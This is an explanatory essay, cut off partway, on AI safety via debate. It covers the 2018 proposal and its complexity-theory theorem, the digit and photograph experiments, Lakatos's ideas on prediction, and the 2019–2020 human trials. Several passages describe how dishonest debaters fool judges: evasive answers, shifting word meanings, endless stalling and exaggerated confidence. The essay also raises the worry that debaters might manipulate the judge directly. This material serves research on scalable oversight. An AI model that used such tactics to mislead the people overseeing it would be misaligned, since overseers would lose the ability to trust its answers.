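# AI safety via debate: its theoretical promises and its experimental record, 2018 to 2026

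## What debate is meant to do, and how prediction differs from adjustment

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that are more capable than the people overseeing them. Two AI systems argue about a question, and a judge who knows less than either of them decides which one wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while working at OpenAI, and supported it with a theorem from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. Researchers have since found ways debate can fail, redesigned it several times, and tried it with people and language models.

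A history like that may mean that researchers could have predicted their results from the theory, or that the theory's supporters kept revising it to fit whatever they had just found. Philosophers of science have argued since at least the 1840s about how to tell these two cases apart and whether the difference matters.

### The supervision problem

Developers shape language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare a model's outputs and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. This works as long as the people can tell good outputs from bad ones. *Empirical Progress on Debate* (Julian Michael, 2024) describes someone who asks an AI for a big report on public policy or scientific experiments but doesn't understand the science well enough to tell whether it is correct.

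Suppose a model writes a 200-page report in which a bad statistical assumption on page 140 reverses the main recommendation. The overseer misses the error and gives the report a high mark because it is clear and well organised. Training then rewards the model for writing a report that looks good, whether or not the statistics are right. Researchers call the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks too hard for the overseer to check directly scalable oversight.

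Irving and colleagues start by asking how much a human can contribute. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image, and a machine can learn by copying. A person can't demonstrate a backflip in a robot's unfamiliar body, but can tell a good one from a bad one. With the two-hundred-page report, the overseer can neither write it nor judge it. A second AI system could point out its flaws, but the alleged flaws may be bogus or too subtle for the overseer to assess, so somebody has to criticise the criticism, and so on. In debate, two systems continue this exchange, attacking each other's arguments until they reach a point that the human can decide.

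### The game, and what to compare it with

The basic game has five steps.

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge looks at the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss (the game is "zero-sum"), and training pushes each debater to raise its own chance of winning.

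Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the choice of a holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. Everything relevant to the choice would form a huge tree of points and counterpoints. The debaters, each trying to win, choose one path through it, so the judge never hears about the beaches or Hawaii. In the policy report example, a rival with something to gain would steer the argument to page 140, and the judge would end up examining a single assumption. According to *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), the judge doesn't need to solve the problem, only to adjudicate between competing solutions.

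The debates take place during training. After training, a user can ask a question and take the answer from step 2 without a debate. People do not have to judge every training debate either, because a model trained to predict human verdicts can judge most of them.

Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model or person argues for one answer to a judge, who can ask questions. Michael and colleagues developed this format in June 2023, after collecting part of the data for *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). The judge chooses between two answers, and the experimenters assign the consultant the correct one half the time. A judge who always believes the consultant therefore scores 50%, the same as guessing.

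Michael treats consultancy as a stand-in for RLHF. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, say more cautiously that it simulates a worst case of RLHF, in which human feedback can't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. They add that consultancy is probably a weak baseline, because the consultant defends a false answer half the time. They therefore also measure how well the judge does with no AI help, since debate could beat consultancy and still leave the judge worse off than working alone.

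In a variant called open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to defend. This is closer to how people ordinarily use an AI assistant. *Confirmation bias* (2025) used open consultancy in its experiments, with an added intervention for some participants. The variant also lets experimenters measure how often a judge accepts a wrong answer that the model itself chose, which the assigned version does not reveal.

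### What a judge can compute, check or settle

The theory of debate replaces the human judge with a fast algorithm, which Irving and colleagues call H. Fast means that its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the length of the question (n² or n³, say, rather than 2ⁿ). The debaters have unlimited computing power. Which questions the judge can decide depends on how much help it gets.

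With no help, the judge answers a question q by computing H(q). The questions it can decide this way make up the class P.

If a stronger party gives the judge a proposed solution x, the judge only has to check it. Finding a conference timetable without clashes may take an enormous search, but checking a finished one is quick. Questions whose solutions can be checked quickly make up NP. The answer is yes if the judge would accept some x, written ∃x H(q, x).

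Some questions can't be settled by checking a single proposed solution. One example is whether the first player can force a win from a given position in Go, with a limit on the number of moves. Finding one strong-looking move isn't enough, because the first player needs a good answer to every possible reply. Written as a formula, the question is whether there is a move x₀ such that for every reply x₁ there is a move x₂, and so on, until the judge looks at the final board (∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H). A novice could not work this out alone, but can learn the answer by watching two perfect players finish the game and counting the score. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, the questions a judge can settle by watching such a contest make up PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. The 2018 theorem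 connects debate to this class.

Theorems of this type guarantee completeness, meaning that a debater defending a true claim can win, and soundness, meaning that an opponent can beat a debater who defends a false one. Both terms come from the study of interactive proofs, in which a powerful prover tries to convince a limited verifier. In practice, strengthening one tends to weaken the other. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of an organiser who checks a timetable by picking requirements at random. If there are twenty requirements, a single check exposes a faulty timetable with a probability of at least 1 in 20. Sixty independent checks give decent soundness, letting a faulty timetable through less than 5% of the time. But if the organiser misreads one entry in a hundred and sees a clash that isn't there, a good timetable passes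 all sixty checks only about 55% of the time.

Two debaters are at equilibrium when neither could improve its chances of winning by changing only its own strategy. The theoretical guarantees apply to debaters at or near equilibrium. As Kenton and colleagues note, the guarantee of accurate supervision holds only once training against the judge's verdicts has converged, so it doesn't cover debaters who happen to argue badly.

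### Hard core and protective belt

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must rule something out, and that scientists should reject the theory if that thing happens. Imre Lakatos, also a philosopher, thought that good scientists often keep the theory anyway, and are right to. His standard example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), was Mercury. Astronomers knew for decades that its orbit shifts in a way Newton's mechanics couldn't account for, but they didn't reject Newton's mechanics. Logic allows this because Newton's laws yield a prediction about the night sky only in combination with many other assumptions, such as the masses and positions of the planets. When the prediction fails, at least one of the laws or assumptions must be false, but the failure doesn't show which.

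Lakatos therefore appraised whole research programmes instead of single theories. A programme is a series of theories with a shared hard core, which its supporters refuse to give up, and a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses, which they revise when predictions fail. *Science and Pseudoscience* (Lakatos 1973), a radio talk, describes the Newtonian hard core as the three laws of mechanics and the law of gravitation. If a planet strays from its predicted path, the Newtonian keeps these laws and rechecks the assumptions about atmospheric refraction, or may postulate an unseen planet and calculate its position.

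This could easily become a licence never to admit a mistake unless each revision is tested by what it newly predicts. Lakatos (1970), in *Science as Successful Prediction*, calls a change theoretically progressive if the new theory predicts some novel fact beyond what its predecessor predicted, and empirically progressive if some of those predictions also come true. A change that isn't both is degenerating. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict when and where a comet would reappear, and the prediction came true after both men had died. Lakatos's example of degeneration was Marxism, which had predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrially developed society. When it happened in Russia, Marxists produced an explanation, but in Lakatos's view the explanation led to no new discovery.

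Supporters can also rescue a theory by narrowing it. Lakatos's early work on mathematics follows the conjecture that in any polyhedron, the number of vertices minus edges plus faces equals two. A solid shaped like a picture frame breaks this rule. Restricting the rule to polyhedra without holes removes the counterexample, but the new rule covers less than the old one and excludes some solids with holes that do obey the formula. If supporters keep adding restrictions in this way, the rule ends up covering only the polyhedra that satisfy it, which makes it true by definition.

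A purely mathematical programme doesn't predict observations, so Lakatos needed another way to judge one. He developed it using the work of Rudolf Carnap, who had set out to show how evidence can partly confirm scientific theories. Carnap solved one sub-problem, found others inside the solution, and by Lakatos's account ended up with technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. It is acceptable for a programme to end up solving a different problem, provided the new one is at least as interesting. Lakatos called the shift degenerating when people solve less interesting problems or, at the extreme, only problems they created along the way.

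### When a known fact counts as a prediction

Lakatos at first required a novel fact to be new in time. This awkwardly excluded Mercury's orbit, which was already known when Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for it, though physicists regard that explanation as one of the theory's great successes. In 1973 Elie Zahar proposed instead that a fact is novel for a theory if it wasn't part of the problem the theory was built to solve. Einstein didn't build his theory around Mercury's orbit, so the orbit counts as novel. John Worrall summarized the idea in a rule, quoted in Carrier's *On Novel Facts* (1988), that "one can't use the same fact twice", once to construct a theory and again to support it. Philosophers call this use-novelty. On this standard, a novel prediction is a consequence that nobody used in building or repairing the theory, even if it was already known to be true.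 Accommodation means changing the theory, or its stated scope, after a result so that the result fits.

John Stuart Mill thought none of this should affect how far we believe a theory, and that successful predictions mainly impress the ignorant. The best reply I know of in this literature is a thought experiment by Patrick Maher, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes.

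The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes a thought experiment by Patrick Maher that supports the opposite view. One person watches ninety-nine coin tosses, writes down the results, and adds a guess about the hundredth. Another person writes down all hundred results before the first toss, and the first ninety-nine turn out to be right. The two lists are identical, but nearly anyone would trust the second person's prediction of the hundredth toss more. Guessing ninety-nine tosses correctly by luck is so improbable that this person presumably has a method, whereas copying down results requires none. Marc Lange then changed one detail, making the tosses alternate strictly between heads and tails. In that case it hardly matters when each person wrote their list, because the pattern is obvious. So prediction may be valuable mostly as a sign that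 something besides the data unifies the theory.

A ban on using the same facts both to build a theory and to support it is also too strict. Deborah Mayo's counterexample is a class's average test score, which fits the scores by construction because a teacher computes it from them, yet nobody doubts it. Worrall allows for such cases by distinguishing support for a particular version of a theory from support for its core. Adams and Leverrier used the irregular orbit of Uranus to work out the position of an unseen planet. The Uranus data supported their version of Newtonian astronomy for anyone who already accepted Newton's laws, but did not support the laws themselves. The later discovery of Neptune did. Worrall contrasts this with Gosse, who reconciled the fossil record with a creation in 4004 BC by supposing that God made the rocks with the fossils already in them. That supposition fits the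 fossils but has no other consequences that anyone could check.

Applying the standard requires some knowledge of which facts a theorist used, and Carrier shows that this can be hard to establish. Some historians trace Lavoisier's theory of combustion to his interest in effervescence, others to the weight that metals gain on heating, and each account excludes different facts from the evidence for the theory. Worrall avoids this problem by asking whether the theory needed the fact or whether the fact follows from the theory's core without tailor-made assumptions, which is a question of logic rather than biography. Carrier objects that this test gives a clear answer only in a limited range of cases, such as when a theorist has tuned a number to match a measurement.

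The verdicts can also change with time. Lakatos warned against "instant rationality" and wanted lenience for young programmes, which may take decades to produce a successful prediction. In 1974 Peter Urbach, a member of Lakatos's circle, argued with his encouragement that the programme of explaining group differences in IQ scores by environment was degenerating. Thirteen years later James Flynn documented large rises in scores between generations, which heredity couldn't explain, and the environmental programme took the lead. Lakatos didn't think it dishonest to stick with a degenerating programme and try to improve it, as long as its supporters keep the record public.

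## 2018: the original proposal, its theorem and its stated conditions

Irving and colleagues first proposed debate publicly in May 2018, in a paper that OpenAI announced the same month. The paper contains a claim about lying, a theorem, a small experiment with images of handwritten digits, and a long section on how debate might fail.

### Lies and refutations

The proposal rests on the claim that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold for some questions and judges but not others. Where it is false, a debater can win by lying well, and training will produce debaters that are good at lying.

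If a debater gives five arguments, the opponent only has to find a flaw in one of them, a rule that works against liars. In competitive debating between people, speakers lose credit for opposing arguments they leave unanswered, so making as many arguments as possible can help. In the AI version, a weak argument only hurts the debater who makes it. Irving and colleagues suspected that human judges might find this unintuitive. A judge who has heard one moving argument and one dull one may go on believing the moving one after the opponent has refuted the dull one.

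Irving and colleagues hoped for three more things if the central claim held. Both debaters would tell the truth as convincingly as they could at equilibrium. Training by self-play, in which a system improves by playing against copies of itself, would get close to that equilibrium and stay there. The resulting systems would be about as capable as systems trained with no safety measures. The second hope looked reasonable because self-play had recently produced superhuman Go players, but Irving and colleagues knew of no theory that explained why self-play should converge.

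*AI safety via debate* allows for questions that debate can't answer by having judges reward a debater who admits ignorance, provided the debater can show that the ignorance is justified. Without that condition, a debater could win every debate by saying "nobody knows". Suppose the question is who wins a certain board game, and the debate can last only 100 moves. Alice says that the game will go on too long to settle. The two then play, and Bob tries to win quickly while Alice tries to hold out. If Bob wins within 100 moves, Alice's claim of ignorance wasn't justified.

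### What each extra statement adds

The judge can settle problems in P without any debaters, and problems in NP if given one proposed solution to check. A delivery firm's questions illustrate why further statements help.

The firm first asks whether a van can visit forty towns on a route shorter than 900 km. Alice can show such a route, and the judge adds up the distances to check it.

Next, the firm asks whether the shortest route crosses a toll bridge. Alice can show a route over the bridge, but the judge can't tell from this whether some shorter route avoids it. Bob wins by showing a shorter route if one exists; otherwise, Alice is right. In symbols, the question is ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), which means there is a route x over the bridge such that, for every rival route y, the judge finds x at least as short.

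The firm then wants to know whether any depot site would let the van finish its round no matter which fifteen of thirty riverside roads flooded. Alice names a site. Bob picks the worst of about 155 million combinations of fifteen roads. If the debate ended there, the judge would have to search for a route around the floods, the sort of problem it can't solve alone. With a third statement, Alice can show the route.

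A debate with a fixed number n of alternating statements can settle exactly the problems in the nth level of the polynomial hierarchy. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the size of the problem, debate can settle the problems in PSPACE.

Theorists believe that each extra statement adds power, but they haven't proved it. They haven't even ruled out that P equals PSPACE, in which case the judge could in principle answer all these questions without debaters. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs that two algebraic classes, VP and VNP, are different. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that since the late 1970s theorists have regarded separating VP from VNP as a warm-up for separating P from NP.

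### The proof that debate equals PSPACE

Irving and colleagues prove their theorem in two sentences because it follows largely from a standard textbook result. *Lecture Notes 7* (Bun, 2023), written for a university course on complexity theory, sets out both halves of that result in full.

The easier half of the theorem is that debate can't settle any question outside PSPACE. A machine can find out who wins under perfect play by going through the possible debates one at a time. It needs to store only the current debate and a few results from finished branches, and it can reuse that memory as it goes. There are just over a million possible debates of twenty yes-or-no statements, but the machine never stores more than about twenty statements at once. The procedure takes exponential time but only polynomial memory, so it stays within PSPACE.

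For the other half, take any computation that uses m bits of memory, counting everything the machine needs to continue. Its complete state at any moment is a string of m bits, so there are at most 2ᵐ possible states. A machine that returns to an earlier state will loop forever, so a computation that finishes must do so in fewer than 2ᵐ steps. With 300 bits, that could be more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe. Two debaters can argue about such a computation even though a record of it would be too long for anyone to read.

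Alice claims that the machine gets from its starting state to the state that means "yes". The debate then goes like this.

1. Alice names the state the machine is in halfway through.
2. Bob picks either the first half or the second half and disputes it.
3. They do the same with the disputed half, and keep going until the two states in dispute are a single step apart.
4. The judge checks whether the machine's rules allow that step.

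If Alice's original claim is true, she can name the real halfway state every time, and whichever half Bob picks will also be true. If the claim is false, at least one half must be false whatever halfway state she names, because two true halves would make the whole claim true. Bob picks a false half each round until only a single step is left, and the judge can see that it is false. Each round halves the number of steps in dispute, so 2³⁰⁰ steps take about 300 rounds.

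The proof depends on having an opponent. Without Bob, Alice would have to justify both halves, then all four quarters, and so on, until the justification had 2³⁰⁰ pieces after 300 rounds. Bun runs into the same problem when turning the game into a logical formula. If the formula says "the first half is true and the second half is true", it doubles in length at every round. Writing "whichever half the opponent picks is true" instead keeps it short.

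*Debate is efficient with your time* later showed that the judge doesn't have to read much of the debate. At the end, Alice writes out every step of the judge's checking procedure, and Bob points to one step that is wrong. If the procedure is a circuit of about a million logic gates, Bob needs twenty bits to identify the gate, and the judge then reads three more bits, which are the gate's two inputs and its output.

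### Counting primes by arguing about them

Irving and colleagues illustrate the method with the problem of counting the primes below a large number x. A computer can quickly test whether a single number is prime, but the best algorithm the authors knew for finding the exact count takes roughly √x steps, which is exponential in the number of digits in x.

For example, there are six primes below x = 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). If Alice says there are seven, she must then say how many lie in each half of the range. Her two numbers must add up to seven, because the judge can check the sum. At least one of them is therefore wrong, and Bob points to it.

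| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Alice's split | True split | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 4 + 3 | 4 + 2 | 8 to 15 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 1 + 2 | 1 + 1 | 12 to 15 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 + 1 | 1 + 0 | 14 to 15 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 + 1 | 0 + 0 | 15 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 15 is prime. The judge notices that 15 is 3 × 5, and Bob wins. Alice could have put the extra prime in another part of the count, but Bob would have challenged that part instead. If Alice had said six and split the count truthfully each time, Bob would have had no false claim to challenge.

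The number of rounds grows very slowly as the range gets larger. *An improved analytic Method for calculating π(x)* (Büthe, 2014) gives the exact number of primes up to 10²⁴ as 18,435,599,767,349,200,867,866. If Alice overstated this by one, the debate would need about eighty splits, and the judge would do eighty small sums and test one number for primality. The same approach works for a simulation of a physical system. Alice states the result at the end and at the midpoint, Bob says which half is wrong, and they keep halving the interval until they disagree about one time step.

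### What has to be true for the theorem to apply

Bob wins the argument about primes only because he knows that there are two primes between 8 and 15. In the larger example, he must know the correct count for ranges of around 10²³ numbers. He can know this because the theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. A debater with less computing power might know that the total is wrong but be unable to tell which half contains the mistake. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) and other later work call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

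The judge in the theorem has limited time but never makes an error, whereas human judges make errors that add up over a long debate.

The theorem also lets the designer choose a judge to suit the problem. For each problem in PSPACE, there is some fast judge under which honest play wins. The judge for primes has to add, subtract and test for primality, and the judge for Go has to know the rules and count the score. But human judges bring whatever abilities and prejudices they already have. Irving and colleagues think that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' capacity limits debate in practice. They leave open whether people are above that threshold.

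Finally, the result is about optimal play. As Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, a winning strategy can exist without training ever finding it. In their model, the debaters have to learn how the judge decides from its verdicts. The paper gives cases in which two opposed debaters never learn to answer correctly, while two cooperating debaters learn to after a fixed number of mistakes.

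Lechner and colleagues also find that wrong verdicts can do more damage here than wrong labels in ordinary machine learning. On some problems they describe, a learner with a perfect judge needs to make at most d mistakes, but if the judge gets k verdicts wrong, every learner can end up making a number of mistakes proportional to d times k. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, the learner's error rate can eventually fall to the share of labels that are wrong.

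Irving and colleagues call the complexity arguments "analogies only" and don't expect any practical system to solve all of PSPACE. They conclude from the theorem that, at least in theory, the quality of human supervision need not limit what a safely trained system can do.

### Convincing a judge that sees six pixels

Language models in 2018 were too weak to hold a debate, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole image and the judge saw only the few pixels they chose to reveal.

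The judge was a neural network that Irving and colleagues had trained beforehand to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen non-black pixels. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six pixels and 48.2% from four. They didn't train it further during the debates, because a judge that learned alongside the debaters would have needed the right answers.

In each game, one player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. They took turns revealing pixels, and neither could misreport a pixel's value. The judge then picked whichever of the two digits it scored higher. The honest player won 88.9% of games with six pixels revealed and 85.2% with four.

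Irving and colleagues played nine games for each image, one for every possible false digit, and gave the liar the win if any of the nine lies worked. The honest player therefore had to beat all nine alternatives, which is about as demanding as getting the judge to name the right digit out of ten, even though the judge chose between only two digits in each game. The honest player did have the advantage of knowing which lie it was up against. The researchers averaged over three runs to reduce noise in the play. Without the averaging, the figures are 87.7% and 83.8%.

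That advantage mattered a great deal. In another version, the liar didn't have to name a digit and won if the judge's top guess among all ten digits was wrong.

| Pixels | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar commits to a digit | Debate, liar doesn't commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

Irving and colleagues relate this to why short debates can work. A liar who has committed to one story can't change it in response to what the opponent reveals, so the honest side has far fewer possibilities to cover. Moving second also helped the honest player. With four pixels and no commitment, the honest player won 68.4% of games when moving second but only 51.0% when moving first, barely better than the judge did with random pixels. When the liar had to commit, the difference was smaller, with the honest player winning 86.7% when moving second and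 83.8% when moving first.

Most of the successful lies involved the digits 8 and 9. A 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8, and a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues put this down to the rule that players could reveal only non-black pixels. An honest player therefore couldn't disprove an 8 by showing a black spot where the 8 would have a stroke.

The debaters in this experiment were not trained. They chose their moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out many continuations of a game before each move and concentrates on the promising ones. The search ran 10,000 trials per move and could consult the judge's network throughout. The results are therefore evidence about what happens when both sides play very well against a fixed judge, but not about whether training would produce such players. The experiment compared the judge's performance after a debate with its performance on random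 pixels. A comparison with pixels all chosen by a single player, honest or dishonest, would also have been useful.

### Cat or dog

Irving and colleagues also built a website on which people could play a similar game in ordinary language. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog, but the judge doesn't. One player tells the truth and the other lies. They can say anything and draw rectangles on a blank copy of the picture, but each may reveal only one real pixel per game.

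Alice, who is honest, might say that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob can't admit that there is an eye there, so he says it is a blade of grass in front of a dog. Alice replies that if it were grass, the top or bottom of the rectangle would also be green. Bob then has to make up a claim about those areas too. Eventually the two disagree about a particular pixel, which Alice reveals.

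Alice can reveal only one pixel, but she can also state the colour of any other. If her claim is false, Bob can use his own pixel to prove it, and if he doesn't, the judge can assume she is right.

The players found it extremely difficult to lie. Irving and colleagues add in the announcement that they usually limited how quickly the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar, because making up a detailed lie is hard. The games were informal, and the team published no count of wins. They also say that someone could easily accept that debate works for cats and dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions.

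### Worries and expectations on record in May 2018

Irving and colleagues listed the following problems in the paper, often with a way to measure them or a possible remedy.

- **Biased judges.** People tend to accept an argument when they already agree with its conclusion, and Bob may be unable to talk them out of it. Irving and colleagues suggested taking a majority vote of several judges, giving more weight to better ones, training them, or at least finding out which questions people can't judge. They proposed picking a subject on which people are prone to bias and seeing whether a second and third statement reduce it.

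- **Judges who can't follow the debate.** Alice says that the first mistake in a proof thousands of pages long is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. The judge doesn't know what the words in the lemma mean, but may still be able to check whether one line follows from the ones before it. Irving and colleagues expected readers to feel uneasy about this, and said that only experiments could show whether people can do it. A debate that ends in an honest admission of ignorance would be fine, but successful lies "could be disastrous".

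- **Combining many lines of evidence.** Some conclusions rest on a lot of weak evidence taken together, whereas a debate follows a single line of argument. One debater could summarise all the evidence and let the other attack any part of the summary. This works when the parts simply add up, as they do with primes, but Irving and colleagues weren't sure that it works in general. They also suggested making debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it.

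- **Weaker systems.** Arguing for an answer may take more capacity than knowing it. Debate would then produce weaker systems than other methods do, and developers would be less likely to use it.

- **Play that is good but not optimal.** No real system will reach the equilibrium. Irving and colleagues hoped that debaters near it would sometimes miss an argument but wouldn't set out to mislead, and admitted that this was "far from a solid argument".

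- **Unstable training.** Two debaters might learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because there are none to expose, after which one of them starts lying again and wins for a while. Keeping a pool of opponents from earlier in training sometimes prevents such cycles in other games, but there is no guarantee.

- **Debates that never settle.** If each new statement still swings the judge to the other side at the end, debate isn't working. Experimenters can measure this by asking for the judge's opinion after different statements.

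- **Random simulation.** The halving method breaks down when each step of a simulation involves chance. A thousand coin tosses could all come up heads, and no single toss would look suspicious. In the same way, Alice could choose the chance events so that each step is plausible and the outcome is wildly improbable. Fixing the random numbers in advance rescues the theorem, but real systems probably couldn't learn to play the resulting game. Irving and colleagues left this problem open, and a solution for debaters of limited computing power came later.

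- **Training AI to be convincing.** They conceded that this sounds like training for deception. Rewarding both debaters for seeming honest would only invite them to agree on a lie. A very capable system might also manipulate the judge directly, so they recommended keeping statements short, which would give the opponent a chance to point out the attempt.

- **Debaters of unequal strength.** If Alice is much stronger than Bob, Alice may be able to tell lies that Bob can't refute. Using the same network for both sides takes care of this, but speaking first or second could still be an advantage. That would be measurable, and the debaters could speak simultaneously or play each question twice with the order reversed.

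- **Testing with extra knowledge in place of extra ability.** Debate is for systems that are more capable than their judges, and in 2018 there were few of these to test. Irving and colleagues therefore proposed giving the debaters information that the judge lacks, replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". The digit and photograph games both do this, and they suggested another in which the debaters read a Wikipedia page and may reveal one word of it. In all three the debaters can show the judge a piece of the hidden material that is guaranteed to be genuine. A debater who has merely reasoned better than the judge may have nothing comparable to show.

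## 2019 to 2020: human trials and the discovery of obfuscated arguments

Irving and colleagues had suggested testing debate by showing the debaters something the judge couldn't see, such as a photograph. In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI that included Irving and Christiano tried a harder test, in which the judge could read the same question as the debaters but understood the subject less well.

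*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, compares this to hiring a physicist and paying according to how good the answers look to a layperson. The physicist can then be paid for lazy or wrong answers that look good. If some set of rules made honesty the best strategy for a human expert, developers might use similar rules to train AI systems. If no set of rules worked on human experts, probably none would work on superhuman systems either.

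### Physics puzzles

Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require little mathematics but a careful understanding of the concepts. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside it floats in water, and the reader must work out what happens to the water level when the ice melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight in water and the air weighs almost nothing.

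The team also tried questions about texts that only the debaters could read in full, but preferred physics because the debaters had to use concepts that confused the judge. A question about slinkies caused trouble because the debaters couldn't find a good explanation for how a slinky behaves, even though videos show the behavior clearly. The team didn't expect debate to work when an expert's only reason for believing an answer is having seen it happen.

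At first the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text. The team planned to have paid online workers judge the transcripts, and to compare them with people who had seen no arguments and people who had read a single explanation of either the right or the wrong answer, which is close to what researchers later called consultancy. But the workers rushed. The team then brought in smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on the task, but the debates still didn't work reliably.

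So the team dropped the statistical comparison and set a target. Judges should find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes, and everyone involved should feel that the liar was at a basic disadvantage. The team ran debates, studied how liars fooled the judges, changed the rules and tried again.

Barnes and colleagues published no accuracy figures, so it is hard to say how close any version came to 90%. In an April 2021 interview with the podcast host Filan, Barnes said that "experiments" was "a slightly strong word" for this work and called it "fiddling around". The work is better evidence about how people can cheat in a debate than about how often judges get the answer right.

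### How liars escaped, and the new rules

In the examples below, Alice is lying and Bob is honest.

Dishonest debaters could easily evade questions when debates were in free text. In one debate about an iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to know what "density varying" meant, then asked a different question. Judges found it hard to keep track of which objections the debaters had addressed.

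The team responded by making debaters break their arguments into separate claims. Under the 2019 rules, a debater supports a position with two to four claims, all within 250 characters. The opponent lists objections, and the debater concedes or disputes each one. One disputed objection becomes the subject of the next round. This continues until the debaters reach a set limit or have nothing left to dispute, and the judge decides the whole debate on the last round. To be cautious, the team let the liar choose which objection to pursue. They also told judges that exactly one debater was honest, so judges could look for a lie instead of weighing two whole arguments.

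Focusing the debate on a single claim doesn't help if every claim is true but the argument is still misleading. Suppose Alice argues that driving to work is cheaper than taking the train because petrol costs £4 and a ticket costs £6. She has left out parking, but Bob has no false claim to attack. In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano describe a remedy they called meta-debate. Each round includes an extra question about which answer is better, given everything said in that round. Bob can debate this question and bring up the parking. They also asked judges which of two answers was better instead of whether a claim was true, since people can argue endlessly about whether "the king of France is bald" is true or false.

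A liar can also change what a word means partway through an argument. In one debate, the liar argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but this doesn't make the water spill. An increase would make the water spill if the term also covered the air, but in that case the displacement doesn't increase. Whichever step the honest debater attacks, the liar can switch to the meaning that makes it true. The honest debater has 250 characters to explain this to a judge who is already confused about displacement.

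The solution was cross-examination, which lets Bob question a saved copy of Alice from the moment she made the statement. The copy has no information about which step Bob will attack, so it can't choose whichever meaning would avoid the attack. If it says only the ice counts, Bob attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it says the air counts too, he attacks the claim that displacement increases. If different copies give different answers, he shows the judge the contradiction.

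The team could not save copies of human debaters, so it used workarounds. In one version, a debater surprised by an answer could rewind the debate to the original statement and replay it from there, which required some good faith on both sides. In another, debaters worked in teams of two, and a teammate who had seen only the early part of the debate answered the question.

Some dishonest debaters could avoid losing by making sure the debate never ended. If the rules pick a debater at random to choose the next topic, Alice, who is lying, can return to the same question every time she is picked. Barnes and Christiano therefore deducted a small part of a debater's score for choosing the topic. The debate ends if neither debater wants to give up the points, and chance decides who chooses if both do. Bob, who is honest, wins his points back when he reaches Alice's error, but Alice can't recover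 hers because Bob hasn't made an error for her to find.

Uncertain claims needed a different way of scoring. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and Bob says 98% while Alice says 99.99%. If the guess closer to the truth wins, Alice wins 98 debates out of 100 by exaggerating. Barnes and Christiano proposed a scoring rule that heavily penalises confident mistakes. With a logarithmic score, Bob does worse than Alice by 0.02 points when the claim is true and better by 5.3 points when it is false. On average, he scores about 0.09 points more than Alice per debate.

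The researchers also changed how debaters deal with claims that depend on each other. Bob may know that Alice's claims A and B can't both be true, without knowing which is false. If he gives each a 50% chance, he seems to be saying that both could be true. Under the new rule, he can say that A has a 50% chance and that B has no chance if A is true. This lets him say there is an error, though he still can't say where.

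### From PSPACE to NEXP

Cross-examination also made debate more powerful in theory. The halving method in the PSPACE proof works only if the judge can read a full description of the machine's memory. If the memory is too large, Alice has to describe it vaguely, and she can later claim to have meant whatever suits her. Barnes and colleagues saw this as the mathematical version of the iceberg problem.

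By their account, a judge can settle questions in NEXP if the debaters have unlimited computing power and can cross-examine each other. NEXP, or nondeterministic exponential time, is what an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture calls "the exponential version of NP". It contains the yes-or-no questions for which every yes answer has a proof that a machine can check in exponential time, without accepting any false proof. The proof may be exponentially long.

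A hypothetical conference has 2³⁰⁰ sessions and a short set of rules about which ones may not overlap. Alice says that a timetable without clashes exists, but she can't write it out. If the judge asks her about a few sessions, she can invent times that fit together, so her answers don't show whether a complete timetable exists.

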